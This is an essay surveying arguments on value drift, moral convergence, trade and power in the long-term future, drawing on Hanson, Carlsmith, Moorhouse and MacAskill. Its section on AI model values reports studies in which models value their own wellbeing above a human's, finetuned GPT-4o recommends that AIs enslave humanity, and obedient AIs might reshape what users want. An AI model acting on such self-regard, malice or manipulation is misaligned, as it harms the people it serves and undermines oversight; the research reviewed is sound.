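Hanson expects our descendants, whether people or machines, to have values alien to ours. He assumes that humans are culturally very flexible, that cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present pace, twenty years would bring as much cultural change as a thousand years do now. People alive today might then share the world with descendants who are strange to them and more powerful than they are.

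On this view, much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson accuses people of "othering" AIs, partly from prejudice against metal minds and partly because change frightens them. When he asked his Twitter followers why AIs worried them more than human descendants did, most said human descendants would still share far more of their values, but Hanson didn't think they could explain why.

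Hanson's assumption about pace is his weakest. He thinks young people drive much of the change in values, and a new generation takes decades to grow up however fast the economy grows. Minds that people can copy or edit would remove this limit, so his argument is stronger for a world full of such minds than for one with only ordinary humans.

In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reads Hanson as arguing that AIs will be more like us than people fear, and that future humans will be less like us than people expect. He thinks Hanson has not argued enough for the first claim. An AI could fit smoothly into the human economy without having human values, and laws that protect people may not restrain AIs that hold most of the hard power.

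Carlsmith takes the second claim more seriously but draws the opposite lesson from it. If drift would make the future worthless by our standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to steer more. People can do this while leaving room for moral progress they would endorse after reflection, rather than imposing today's opinions on everyone. They can also steer without brainwashing anyone. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and you divert it to a button that will create Bill, who believes in moral duties. You haven't tampered with Sally's mind, because she never existed.

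Hanson suggests that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make their descendants keep Greek values. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their values, and that even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be. He suggests asking instead whether the Greeks, after reflection, would approve of us. If a good argument could have persuaded Aristotle that slavery was wrong, then preserving slavery forever would have been a mistake by his own standards.

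But Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. If the Greeks would still be horrified by us after full reflection, their example is a poor argument for letting the same thing happen to us. Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling what future people value, and he thinks Hanson is right to point to that unease.

Since 2024 Hanson has also written a long series of posts warning about drift, though mainly because he thinks it makes societies less able to survive. *Our Big Oops* (Hanson 2025) compares humanity to a car whose driver can no longer steer well enough for the speed and the road. Three hundred years ago, the world had hundreds of thousands of fairly separate peasant cultures. War, famine and disease were common, and when a culture took up habits that weakened it, its neighbours soon replaced it. Today elites across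 the world share one culture, cultures rarely die, and activists become heroes by changing norms. Firms still compete, so technology keeps improving, but few things test the norms that people find hard to change on their own, such as how many children a couple should have.

Values that nothing tests may wander at random or slide back towards human nature. *Staying Like Foragers* (Hanson, 2026) argues that they slide back. In Hanson's account, farming made people accept hierarchy, hard work and religious discipline. Now that people are rich and safe, they are returning to the ways of earlier foragers, who were more equal and settled problems by talking until they agreed. Hanson asked three AI models to list 100 cultural changes in the West in each of four periods and to classify each as a move towards foragers' or farmers' ways. Of the changes the models could classify, 89% in the last century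 were towards foragers' ways, compared with 59% and 65% in the two centuries before that, and 37% between 1400 and 1726.

This is weak evidence, because the same models chose the changes and scored them. Hanson has also been publishing the theory since 2010, so the models' answers may reflect his writing. But the theory offers another explanation of the liberal trend that Huemer attributes to moral truth. If it is right, people are converging on the temperament of their distant ancestors, and poverty might make them harsher again.

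Hanson's claim about a single world culture also partly conflicts with Jackson and Medvedev's finding that countries have moved apart on most of the values they studied, though he is talking about elites and the surveys covered whole populations. *Cultural Evolution* (Galor, Klemp and Wainstock, 2026) gives another reason to expect differences to last. It argues that adapting to a common environment makes people's values more alike, but that societies descended from more diverse prehistoric populations remain more culturally diverse.

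If elites stop having children, others may replace them. The Amish and the Haredim, who are strictly Orthodox Jews, have doubled in number about every twenty years. North America has roughly 400,000 Amish, and fifteen more doublings over three centuries would make about 13 billion. Hanson accepts that this projection is naive, but he thinks it is more likely than any other specific scenario. The projection requires almost all the children to stay, yet outside ideas can reach them much faster than the population can grow. If the Amish did replace everyone else and grow rich, Hanson expects that their values would drift too. In October 2026 he still warned that civilisations may rise and fall indefinitely unless people find some way to adapt other than mass death and fragmentation.

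AI might bring competition back. Hanson (2024), in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, expects that if the law allows people to copy digital minds freely, there will soon be so many of them that their wages fall to subsistence level. Cultures that wasted resources would then disappear, as peasant cultures once did. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* he is a little more hopeful, because people who would never let capitalism run more of human life may let it run the world of AIs. But this would produce only profitable values. The AIs would also change the markets that select them, so nobody could predict which values those would be.

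Tan (2026), in *The sterile society*, worries that selection is too strong. When organisations compete, those that pursue easily measured targets most efficiently crowd out the rest. Tan thinks modern technology has made this competition so intense that popular culture, academic work and cities are becoming more uniform. This process resembles what Nguyen calls value capture, except that here the people who resist lose their place to people who don't.

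Hanson and Tan could both be right, since films and academic papers face much stronger market competition than norms about marriage do. Competition has also had better results. Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, argues that rivalry between groups drove the rise of large-scale cooperation, which most people value. Still, members of a group can cooperate with each other in order to plunder their neighbours.

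### The advantage of patience

Some values could spread without conflict because the people who hold them save more. Suppose that patient people own 1% of the world's wealth and impatient people own the rest, and that everyone earns 5% a year on their wealth. The patient reinvest all of their earnings. The impatient spend four-fifths of theirs, so their wealth grows by only 1% a year. After a century the patient own about a third of the wealth, and after two centuries about 96%.

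Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why this might favour altruism. Someone who cares only about their own life has little reason to save for the year 2300, but someone who cares equally about everyone, whenever they live, may save now to help more people later. They might also have more children for the same reason. If such people are also more willing to ask what is really good and act on the answer, they could gradually come to control the future.

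But money grows at the same rate whatever its owner wants it for. When Benjamin Franklin died in 1790, he left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia, to lend to young tradesmen and invest for two hundred years. By 1990 Boston's fund had grown to about $5 million. It would have grown just as much if Franklin had intended it for a monument to himself. A selfish person who expected to live for thousands of years could be as patient as any altruist, and so could the followers of a mistaken ideology. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that it may be right to care less about the distant future, in which case this process would favour people who were wrong.

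It also takes time. In the example above, the patient own only about 2% after twenty years. If people settle who controls the galaxies soon after advanced AI arrives, and the settlement lasts, saving will have had almost no effect. (Patient people might gain influence sooner by trading with impatient ones, giving up resources now for a larger share later.)

### What the rich want more of

Growing wealth could change what people do even if their values stay the same. Most people have some selfish wants and some wish to do good. Selfish wants usually become less urgent as people satisfy them, since a tenth house adds less to your life than the first. But if you want to help strangers, and there are enough of them, your millionth dollar may help as much as your first.

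Suppose Owen gets ln(*x*) units of satisfaction from spending *x* dollars a year on himself, and one millionth of a unit from each dollar he gives to strangers. An extra dollar spent on himself adds about 1/*x* units, so he spends on himself until *x* reaches $1 million and gives away the rest. With the same values, he would give nothing on an income of $100,000 and 99.9% on an income of $1 billion. People in the future may be millions of times richer than we are, so even those who are only slightly altruistic might eventually spend nearly all their money on others.

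The conclusion depends on Owen running out of selfish things to buy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill give examples of selfish wants that might have no limit. A person could think 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of themselves as possible. Others might collect galaxies, or build more and more shrines to themselves. Some might only want bigger works of art than their rivals, and two such people could spend any amount trying to outdo each other.

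If Owen also gets *two* millionths of a unit from each dollar he spends on copies of himself, he never gives anything away. He spends $500,000 a year on ordinary comforts and everything else on copies, however rich he becomes. As with Ruth's bliss, all the extra money goes to the strongest want that never fades. That want may be generosity, but it could as easily be vanity or devotion to a cause.

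Moorhouse and MacAskill also look at how much very rich people give away now. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital. They give away about $50 billion a year, or roughly 6% of that income. There is little sign that richer people generally give a larger share, and within rich countries they may give a smaller one.

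Billionaires reinvest much of the other $750 billion, so this comparison doesn't show that they have found endless selfish uses for it. More than 240 of the world's richest people and couples have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise to give away at least half of their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Some of them may mean it, in which case the low figure partly reflects delay. People who become billionaires may also be unusually fond of accumulating money. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the figure as only weak evidence. It does count against the simplest version of the hopeful argument, in which people start giving away most of their income once they have everything money can buy. Future technology will probably also give them many more selfish things to buy.

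Even if the rich gave away almost everything, they might give it to different causes. Ruth and Owen are both altruists, and their altruism leads each of them to want to fill galaxies with a different kind of mind.

### The values of AI models

AIs may eventually hold much of the power themselves, and their values come largely from training. A company first trains a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then trains the model further to behave as the company wants. An AI is *unaligned* if it ends up with goals its makers didn't intend.

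Barnett, who used population growth to criticise Carlsmith's argument, has also argued that unaligned AIs might be about as morally valuable as humans. He makes the case from the standpoint of total utilitarians, many of whom think losing control to such AIs would waste nearly all the value of the future. Barnett replies that they are comparing the AIs with humans who share their own ideals. Most people aren't total utilitarians, and many dislike the idea of filling the universe with as much happiness as possible and would probably use their share for other things. AIs that had learned from human writing might have many human concerns, and Barnett sees no strong reason to think they would produce less happiness than people.

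Barnett also challenges people who would trust future humans to reflect on their behalf. They are already willing to give the task to strangers who don't share their present values. If some AIs would eventually reach the same conclusions as those strangers, it seems arbitrary to refuse them because of their species. Barnett himself has little faith in moral reflection. He is an anti-realist who expects that both humans and AIs would replace his goals with their own.

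One of Barnett's opponents answered that humans will probably agree more as they reflect and become much smarter, and that many human objections to utilitarian conclusions may turn out to be biases. This opponent guessed that leaving the future to other humans would cut its value by a factor of 5 to 20, and that leaving it to unaligned AIs would cut it by a factor of 20 to 100. On these guesses, a future run by humans would be four or five times as valuable as one run by AIs. But the opponent accepts much of Barnett's point, since both futures would lose most of the possible value.

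Another objection is that the AIs might feel nothing, in which case a universe full of them would contain no happiness, however much they had learned from human writing. Barnett's case also depends on his standard of value, since a total utilitarian may not care who is happy, while most parents would care a great deal if machines replaced their grandchildren. Finally, his argument lowers the estimated value of a human future at least as much as it raises that of an AI one, so the two could be about equally valuable because both are nearly worthless.

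Researchers have begun to test whether AI models have stable values and whether different models share them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They then looked for scores, one for each outcome, that would predict a model's choices. The scores predicted the choices of larger models better, and these models were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. More capable models also had more similar scores.

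Some of what the models seemed to value would alarm their makers. The choices of GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, implied that it valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Critics doubt that such choices reveal values. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in how they presented a question could greatly change the preferences models expressed. A model forced to choose between two groups of people may appear to favour one, even if it would have called them equal given the chance. Mazeika's team asked each question with the options in both orders and counted a model as indifferent if it always picked the first. A sceptic could say that such a model wasn't weighing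 the outcomes at all.

Models also disagree more when they must choose between values. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Jifan Zhang and colleagues gave twelve leading models more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between values, such as fairness and profit. The models disagreed sharply in over 70,000 cases. Similarly, the people surveyed mostly approve of the same things but weigh them differently.

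A little extra training can change a model's apparent values. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, sometimes recommending that AIs enslave humanity. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were malicious. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a class. Since the code was the same, the effect depended on what the code implied about whoever was writing it.

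Long conversations can have a milder effect. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues studied three models whose inner workings anyone can examine, and found a pattern of activity that showed how closely a model was keeping to its usual role as a helpful assistant. The models stayed in that role when they helped with programming, but tended to leave it when users were in emotional distress or asked about the model's own nature.

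These experiments support a limited kind of convergence. Companies train their models on much of the same text and want many of the same things from them, which is enough to explain why the models often agree. They would also agree if that text repeated the same mistakes. Modest retraining can turn a model malicious, so the similarity may last only as long as companies want similar products.

Obedient AIs could also change what people value. An AI whose only goal is to give people what they want could succeed by persuading them to want things that are easy to provide. Telling the AI not to influence anyone wouldn't solve this, because people's values respond to the world they live in, and a world with such AIs would be very different from ours.

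### What is good and what spreads

The Shakers, a Christian sect whose members are celibate, numbered several thousand in the nineteenth century and now number only a handful. Unlike their neighbours, they didn't have children, which explains why so few people now live as they did, whether or not celibacy is holy.

If everyone in the year 3000 held the same values, it would matter why. They might have understood something true, or everyone who disagreed might have died out, run out of money or lost customers. One test is whether the same values would have spread even if they were wrong. Patience would have, because compound interest makes patient investors richer whatever cause they support. Opposition to slavery is a harder case, because people used both argument and force to achieve abolition.

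Hanson would object that this makes survival sound less important than it is. He writes in *Our Big Oops* that "maladaptive lineages go away", and people who leave no successors can't achieve anything in the long run. That gives Ruth a reason to save money and raise children, so that somebody will be there to fill her galaxy with bliss. But in *The End of Culture* he goes further and suggests that people should change their values to care more about adapting. People who valued adapting for its own sake would have to count a family as a success even if it survived for a million years by giving up everything its founders loved. Ruth's descendants, for example, could own every galaxy within reach and have no interest in bliss.

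## What divergence would mean for the worth of the future

If Ruth's descendants own every galaxy but use none of them for bliss, her project has failed. Whether she should call the whole future a failure depends on how much she values what they do instead. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that on most plausible moral views the loss would be huge, because few of the futures humanity is likely to reach come close to the best feasible one. It calls a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible future, and a "eutopia" if it has more than 90%.

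### One flaw can be enough

On most moral views, the present is already a disaster of some kind. Opponents of abortion point to more than 70 million abortions a year, environmentalists see species disappearing, and many religious believers think that most people follow the wrong faith or none. These people can't all be right, but each describes a world that has lost much of its value through one kind of mistake that most people don't consider a mistake.

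Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that their common-sense utopia could contain mistakes like this too. Its citizens might be delighted with their lives but own digital minds that could have been far better off. They might ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs. Some questions have no safe choice, such as whether to settle the stars, because either option would be a catastrophe for someone, depending on whether they want the universe left wild or full of life.

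The essay illustrates how much value such mistakes could destroy by multiplying a future's scores on several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. In a model like this, errors of 1% do little harm, as the section on small differences showed. But a society that scored 0.8 out of 1 on each of ten factors would achieve only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the possible value.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's own version, each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, and a future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. About one future in a thousand is worth more than 0.48. They compare this with a person who has good friends, money and physical health but suffers from severe depression. Only one problem separates that person from an excellent life, but their wellbeing may be much closer to the average person's.

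The model assumes that the factors are independent. If all five always had the same score because the same wisdom or foolishness lay behind them, the average future would be worth 1/6, or about 0.17, which is more than five times its worth with independent factors. The modeler also chooses the number of factors. One critic pointed out that with hundreds of them, the average future could be worth 10²⁰ times less than a near-best one. But the best feasible future is one that humanity has at least a slim chance of reaching, so with hundreds of independent factors it would also be very far from perfect.

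The same critic made the more serious objection that the model leaves out every future that is worse than nothing, because multiplying numbers between 0 and 1 never gives a result below 0. In such a future, people might spread suffering wildlife to other planets, or punish wrongdoers for far longer than anyone deserves. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explains that the essays left these futures out to keep the argument focused, and that neither author thinks they are very unlikely or worth ignoring. Leaving them out still matters in practice, because giving humanity more power is harmless if the worst it can do is waste that power, but could be a mistake if many futures are terrible.

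To repair the model, it would be better to count the bad things separately and subtract them than to let the factors fall below 0. Two negative factors multiply to make a positive number, so a world with both torture and slavery might come out as good. If a future scores 0.8 on all ten factors, their product is about 0.11, and subtracting 0.2 for suffering brings its worth to about −0.09.

### Fussy and easygoing views

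Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if very few of the likely futures are mostly great by its standards, and *easygoing* if many are. They assume that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. A view is fussy if, under these assumptions, a mostly great future has less than, say, a 1% chance.

Many people would probably describe themselves as easygoing, in that they want everyone to be free, safe and rich, and don't much mind what people do after that. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this position is surprisingly hard to defend once we consider how value grows as people put more resources to good use.

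On an *unbounded* view, there is no limit to how good things can get. In the simplest version, value rises in proportion to resources, so twice as many galaxies full of happy people are twice as good. A mostly great future then requires using most of the galaxies within reach. If the best uses are far better than ordinary ones, it also requires using them in nearly the best way.

The evidence on that last point is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, also gives evidence on the other side. A light has to become many times more powerful to look a little brighter, and pleasure may work similarly. The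 essay also asks readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible and a 99.9% chance of ten years that are neither good nor bad. Most readers will probably prefer the certain option, which suggests that they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had. MacAskill and Assadi leave the question open, partly because human brains didn't evolve to feel as good as possible. If the best uses of a galaxy were only twice as good as ordinary decent ones, unbounded views would be much less fussy.

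On a *bounded* view, value has a ceiling. This fits most people's reluctance to give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of extinction. But if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can affect only a tiny part of the total. Over such a small range, a smooth curve is almost a straight line, so in practice this view is as fussy as an unbounded one.

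The ceiling could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. A common-sense utopia around one star might then be more than halfway to it, as the easygoing person hoped. But that still depends on how bad things count under this view.

Suppose people settle all of the roughly 10²² stars within reach, and life is wonderful around every star but one, which has as much misery as a common-sense utopia has joy. Suppose also that a moral view totals the good and the bad separately, with a limit on how much value the good can add and an equal limit on how much the bad can subtract. The good comes very close to its limit, but the misery around one star is enough to take the bad more than halfway to its own. On this view, the whole future is therefore worth less than half of the maximum. Its value depends very little on what people do with most of the stars, but even a tiny proportion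 of misery greatly reduces it.

If the view subtracts the bad from the good *before* applying the ceiling, one miserable star makes almost no difference. This view is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence. If a future contained a million galaxies of torture and just enough happy galaxies to bring the total to 0, adding a common-sense utopia around a single star would make that future mostly great.

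Many people also think that badness has no floor, because a hell twice as large seems twice as bad. Combined with a low ceiling on goodness, this can make extinction better in expectation than survival, which people who adopt an easygoing view because it sounds moderate may not expect. MacAskill and Assadi calculate that if a common-sense utopia is close to the ceiling, humanity's survival is bad in expectation once the chance that someone will fill the reachable universe with misery exceeds about one in 10²².

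Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible views are fussy after sorting views that can assign a number to every future, but many people's values may not work like that. Someone can think that a universe of art and a universe of prayer would both be good without thinking that one is better or that they are equally good. For that person, it is unclear what losing 90% of the possible value would mean.

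Someone who can't decide between the views might average them. In one of the essay's examples, a common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on two bounded views and 0.0001 on an unbounded one, so a person who finds the three equally likely would value it at about 0.53. But this average assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is equally large on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the more plausible ways of comparing the views give the unbounded one more influence.

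### Trade without agreement

People with a fussy moral view can still get most of what they want if they can make deals. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can get most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth, because most of the owners would rather have his money. Moral minorities could trade in the same way. If most people would be happy with a common-sense utopia throughout the Milky Way, and a small group of total utilitarians wants the other galaxies, both groups can have nearly everything they want.

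People can make deals like this when they value different things. Some may care most about our own solar system, while others may be happy with a distant galaxy, even if aliens might already live there. Superintelligent advisers could find trades that people would have missed and write unbreakable contracts.

Trade does much less for people who want unlimited amounts of different things, such as Ruth and Owen. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) shows how little they could gain by filling both galaxies with minds that suit them both. Even if such minds were 99.999% as good as ideal by each friend's standards, trade would only double what each had, because each already owned one of the two galaxies. With a hundred owners, a hundredfold gain would require something close to ideal by a hundred different standards, which probably doesn't exist.

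People with similar values can find it harder to trade than people with different ones. Two believers might both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, and agree that nobody can worship both. Each would do better to bargain with an environmentalist, who might accept a beautiful wilderness with a few temples in it.

So if, on the right moral view, more is always better, much depends on how many galaxies its holders control before they start trading. They may begin with a larger share than their share of the population, since most people's wants are modest and few will compete for distant galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that a group of altruists who made up one in 10,000 people would make up about one in 1,000 of those who want as much as they can get. They also warn that this advantage could shrink as wealth and long reflection give more people unlimited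 wants.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

The essay on moral public goods describes a more promising kind of deal. A *moral public good* is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries, but that nobody wants enough to pay for alone.

Imagine a million people own one galaxy each. They can fill their galaxies with copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everyone values a little. Each owner cares a thousand times as much about a galaxy of their own copies as about a galaxy of happy civilisations. Without an agreement, they all make copies. But if they all agree to switch, each gives up one galaxy they value at 1,000 and gains a million galaxies they value at 1 each, so they are all a thousand times better off by their own standards.

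The essay then gives an example with $100 trillion and people who care five billion times as much about copies of themselves as about the shared good. They also want ordinary comforts, which matter less to them the more they have.

| Who controls the money | Ordinary comforts | Copies of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with no agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
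| 10 billion people with an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Under the agreement, everyone matches everyone else's contribution, so each dollar a person gives up produces $10 billion of the shared good. That is worth twice as much to them as a dollar's worth of copies. With fewer than five billion people, the deal would fail, because copies would still be the better buy. (In the earlier model of shared and private goods, Ruth and Owen ran out of shared goods to buy. This essay assumes a shared good that people always want more of.)

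The paper concludes that the future will probably go better if many people share power and can also coordinate. Coordination is difficult because everybody would like the others to pay. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs can fail because one person refuses. If it takes effect when 90% sign, each person has a reason to want to be among the other 10%. People who can edit their own minds might even stop caring about the shared good so that nobody asks them to contribute. The paper finds no voluntary scheme that solves this, so it favours a government that can tax people and spend the money on goods they vote for.

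They also discuss a stranger solution called *evidential cooperation in large worlds*. If the universe contains a huge number of people who decide much as you do, your own choice is evidence of what they will choose. If you contribute to the shared good, many of them probably do too, and you can't expect to benefit from their contributions without making your own. This reasoning could persuade even a dictator with nobody on Earth to bargain with. But it works only on people who accept a disputed theory of how to make decisions and believe that enough others think like them.

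The case for spreading power also depends on people's preferences. Today many people seem to give a fixed share of their income to good causes, however much good each dollar does, so an agreement to match contributions would not change how much they give. If people's selfish wants can eventually be satisfied, one ruler may spend more on the shared good than many people sharing power would, because the larger group would have ten billion sets of selfish wants to satisfy first.

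The shared good may also not be what matters most. Someone who cares a hundred times as much about their nation as about humanity would rather pool money with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people of all nations. People might also agree on something harmful, such as cruel punishments for wrongdoers. Ruth and Owen may both see the galaxies fill with pleasant, ordinary lives, which each of them likes a little but considers a poor use of the space.

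### Threats and concentrated power

Bargaining can also make the future worse. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice could threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he gives in, he has fewer resources for what he values, and if he refuses, she may carry out the threat. Either way, he would probably prefer that Alice had never existed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who hold the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries a threat out. If some threats are carried out, the harm could outweigh a great deal of good, especially if misery takes fewer resources to produce than joy or matters more. Few people have written about the problem, partly because publicity might encourage threats, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't studied it closely.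 They aren't sure that everyone would accept laws against such threats, or that the laws would last.

Concentrated power creates a different problem, since people can't bargain for a moral view if none of them holds it. Suppose one person in 10,000 holds the right view. If ten people picked at random rule the world, the chance that at least one of them holds it is about 0.1%. With 100,000 rulers, the chance is more than 99.99%. Real rulers are not a random sample, and people who fight their way to power may be less likely than average to care about what is right.

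Sharing power widely doesn't guarantee a good bargain either. A majority could ban something it doesn't care for, even if a minority values it above everything else. A bargain may also be easier to reach while people are still fairly poor, when they may give up their claim to distant galaxies in return for a comfortable life. Once they are rich, their remaining wants may be unlimited and so much harder to satisfy.

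### What the future might be worth

In a simple model that connects these questions, humanity survives and has a 5% chance of converging on the right moral view and acting on it. If it does, the future achieves its full potential value. Otherwise, people with the right view control a thousandth of all resources, and everyone else's projects are worth nothing. The expected value of the future is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

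If value rises in proportion to the resources that serve the right view, the expected value is

(0.05 × 100%) + (0.95 × 0.1%) ≈ 5.1%

Nearly all of it comes from the small chance of convergence. Now suppose that value rises in proportion only until 1% of resources serve the right view, and is then complete. A thousandth of resources is a tenth of what is needed, so the expected value is

(0.05 × 100%) + (0.95 × 10%) = 14.5%

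If a thousandth of resources is enough on its own, the future reaches its full potential whether or not people converge. The table shows the effect of changing the chance of convergence.

| Chance of convergence | Value always rises with resources | Complete at 1% of resources | Complete at 0.1% of resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 10.9% | 100% |
| 5% | 5.1% | 14.5% | 100% |
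| 20% | 20.1% | 28% | 100% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 55% | 100% |

In the first column of results, the expected value is almost the same as the chance of convergence. A trade that doubled what the minority could achieve would raise the expected value only from 5.1% to 5.2% in that column, but from 14.5% to 24% in the next.

The model's estimates are too low in that they give no value to other people's projects, which would probably have some, and too high in that they leave out harm. Suppose that when people don't converge, 1% of all resources go to carrying out threats. Suppose also that each unit of these resources does as much harm as the first units spent on the right view do good, and that harm has no limit. With a 5% chance of convergence, the first column then falls from 5.1% to 4.1%, the next from 14.5% to about −80%, and the last from 100% to −850%.

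Using resources for harm lowers the worth of the future most on the most easygoing view, because on that view a small share of resources can produce all possible good. If a thousandth of all resources is enough, then ten times as many resources used for harm can do ten times as much damage, and no further good can make up for it. So people with modest hopes for the future may have the strongest reason to prevent threats.

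MacAskill has published three estimates of what the future is worth if humanity survives. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he put it at less than 1% of what it could be. After encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, he moved closer to 10%, and after studying them further he settled on 5–10%. These are personal judgements, not results of a calculation like the one above. Two people could agree on 10% for different reasons, since one might think that value always rises with resources and that convergence has about a 10% chance, while the other might think that convergence is impossible but that 1% of resources would be enough.

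### Survival or better values?

These estimates affect what people who care about the long-term future should work on. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, can expect to achieve 10% of the future's potential value. The expected value is then 8% of the potential. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future perfect if humanity survives would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that, by this measure, the problem of improving the future is 36 times as large as the problem of ensuring survival.

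But if people who survive are likely to converge and can expect 90% of the potential value, making survival certain would add 18 points, and perfecting the future only 8. Someone who expects convergence should concentrate on keeping humanity alive and its options open, so that people have time to find the right view, while someone who doesn't has more reason to influence which values prevail or how people with different values will share the future. These figures measure only the size of each problem, and preventing a pandemic may be much easier than improving the values people hold in the year 3000.

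Bostrom proposed *Maxipok*, a rule of thumb that anyone trying to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or anything else that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that Maxipok makes sense as a sole aim only if nearly all futures are either close to the best or close to worthless. Suppose that forming a world government would cut the risk of extinction from terrorism from 1% to 0, but would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5% by making it more authoritarian and less diverse. If the future would otherwise be worth 100, the lower risk would add 1 to its expected value and the other changes would subtract 5, but someone following Maxipok would still favour the world government because it makes extinction less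 likely.

The possibility of dividing up the galaxies also counts against an all-or-nothing view of the future's value. If some groups use their galaxies superbly and others waste them, that value could fall anywhere between the two extremes, and a small change in how the galaxies are divided would make a lasting difference.

Defenders of Maxipok reply that a rule of thumb doesn't have to be right every time. One thinks that most lasting changes for the worse would destroy more than 90% of the future's value, which would make them existential catastrophes anyway. Another reader points out that rival governments may be able to agree not to end the world, but will find it much harder to agree on which values should last. This is a good reason to prefer survival as a shared goal, even for people who don't think it's the only thing that matters.

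MacAskill and Assadi would like people to delay irreversible decisions or improve the way they make them. For example, governments could temporarily ban claims on resources in space, or write treaties that expire unless their members renew them. They could also make sure no single country or company controls the institutions that govern advanced AI.

Which of these projects matters most depends on how value rises with resources. In the model, if value always rises with resources, raising the chance of convergence from 5% to 10% adds 5 percentage points, while doubling the minority's share adds 0.1. If value reaches its maximum at 1% of resources, doubling the minority's share adds 9.5 points, while raising the chance of convergence adds 4.5. For views that are even easier to satisfy, Moorhouse and MacAskill recommend setting aside a small fraction of all resources, since this would take very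 little from everyone else.

By contrast, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, expects a wonderful future if people build superintelligent AI that does what they would ideally want, and a lifeless waste if they build one that doesn't. Soares ranks a future run by humans who never build superintelligence far below the first, one run by a randomly chosen alien species far below that, and the lifeless waste far lower still. Soares doesn't want to preserve today's values, and hopes that our descendants will have goals that would astonish us. But that kind of growth requires a capacity for it and should be guided by sympathy for other kinds of mind, and Soares doubts that a badly designed AI would have either. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, people who expect superintelligence often hold a similar view, that the outcome will be all or nothing, depending on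 whether AI does what people intend.

If Soares is right, people should work on survival and on making AI safe, because the rest will probably follow. But this assumes that, after reflection, humans would agree with each other much more than with aliens or AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that is the least likely possibility if the target is narrow (see the section on reflection). The phrase "what we would ideally want" also obscures the fact that people might ideally want different things. Ruth and Owen could each build an AI that did exactly what its owner would ideally want, and each could still end up with galaxies that the other thought worthless.

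Moorhouse and MacAskill compare humanity to a ship looking for a small island. One reader of the essays objected to having a target at all, and asked why the crew should aim for an island they will probably miss when they could improve the ship and head for better waters. In practice the two approaches overlap a good deal, since delaying irreversible decisions and improving institutions would help with either. They conflict when conditions that people find comfortable lead away from the target. For instance, a society might have to choose between a permanent settlement that nearly everyone likes and another century of argument.

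### Does the argument justify seizing power?

If the future will be nearly worthless unless it follows your values, and nobody else will come to share them, you seem to have a reason to get as much power as you can. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this conclusion, mainly by comparing how much good an ordinary person could do in two situations.

In one scenario, people's moral views never converge. You have a billionth of the world's power, and by your standards the future is on course for a hundred-millionth of the value it would have if you ruled everything. If you spend your life seeking power and multiply your share by a hundred, you raise the future's value by only about a millionth of that maximum.

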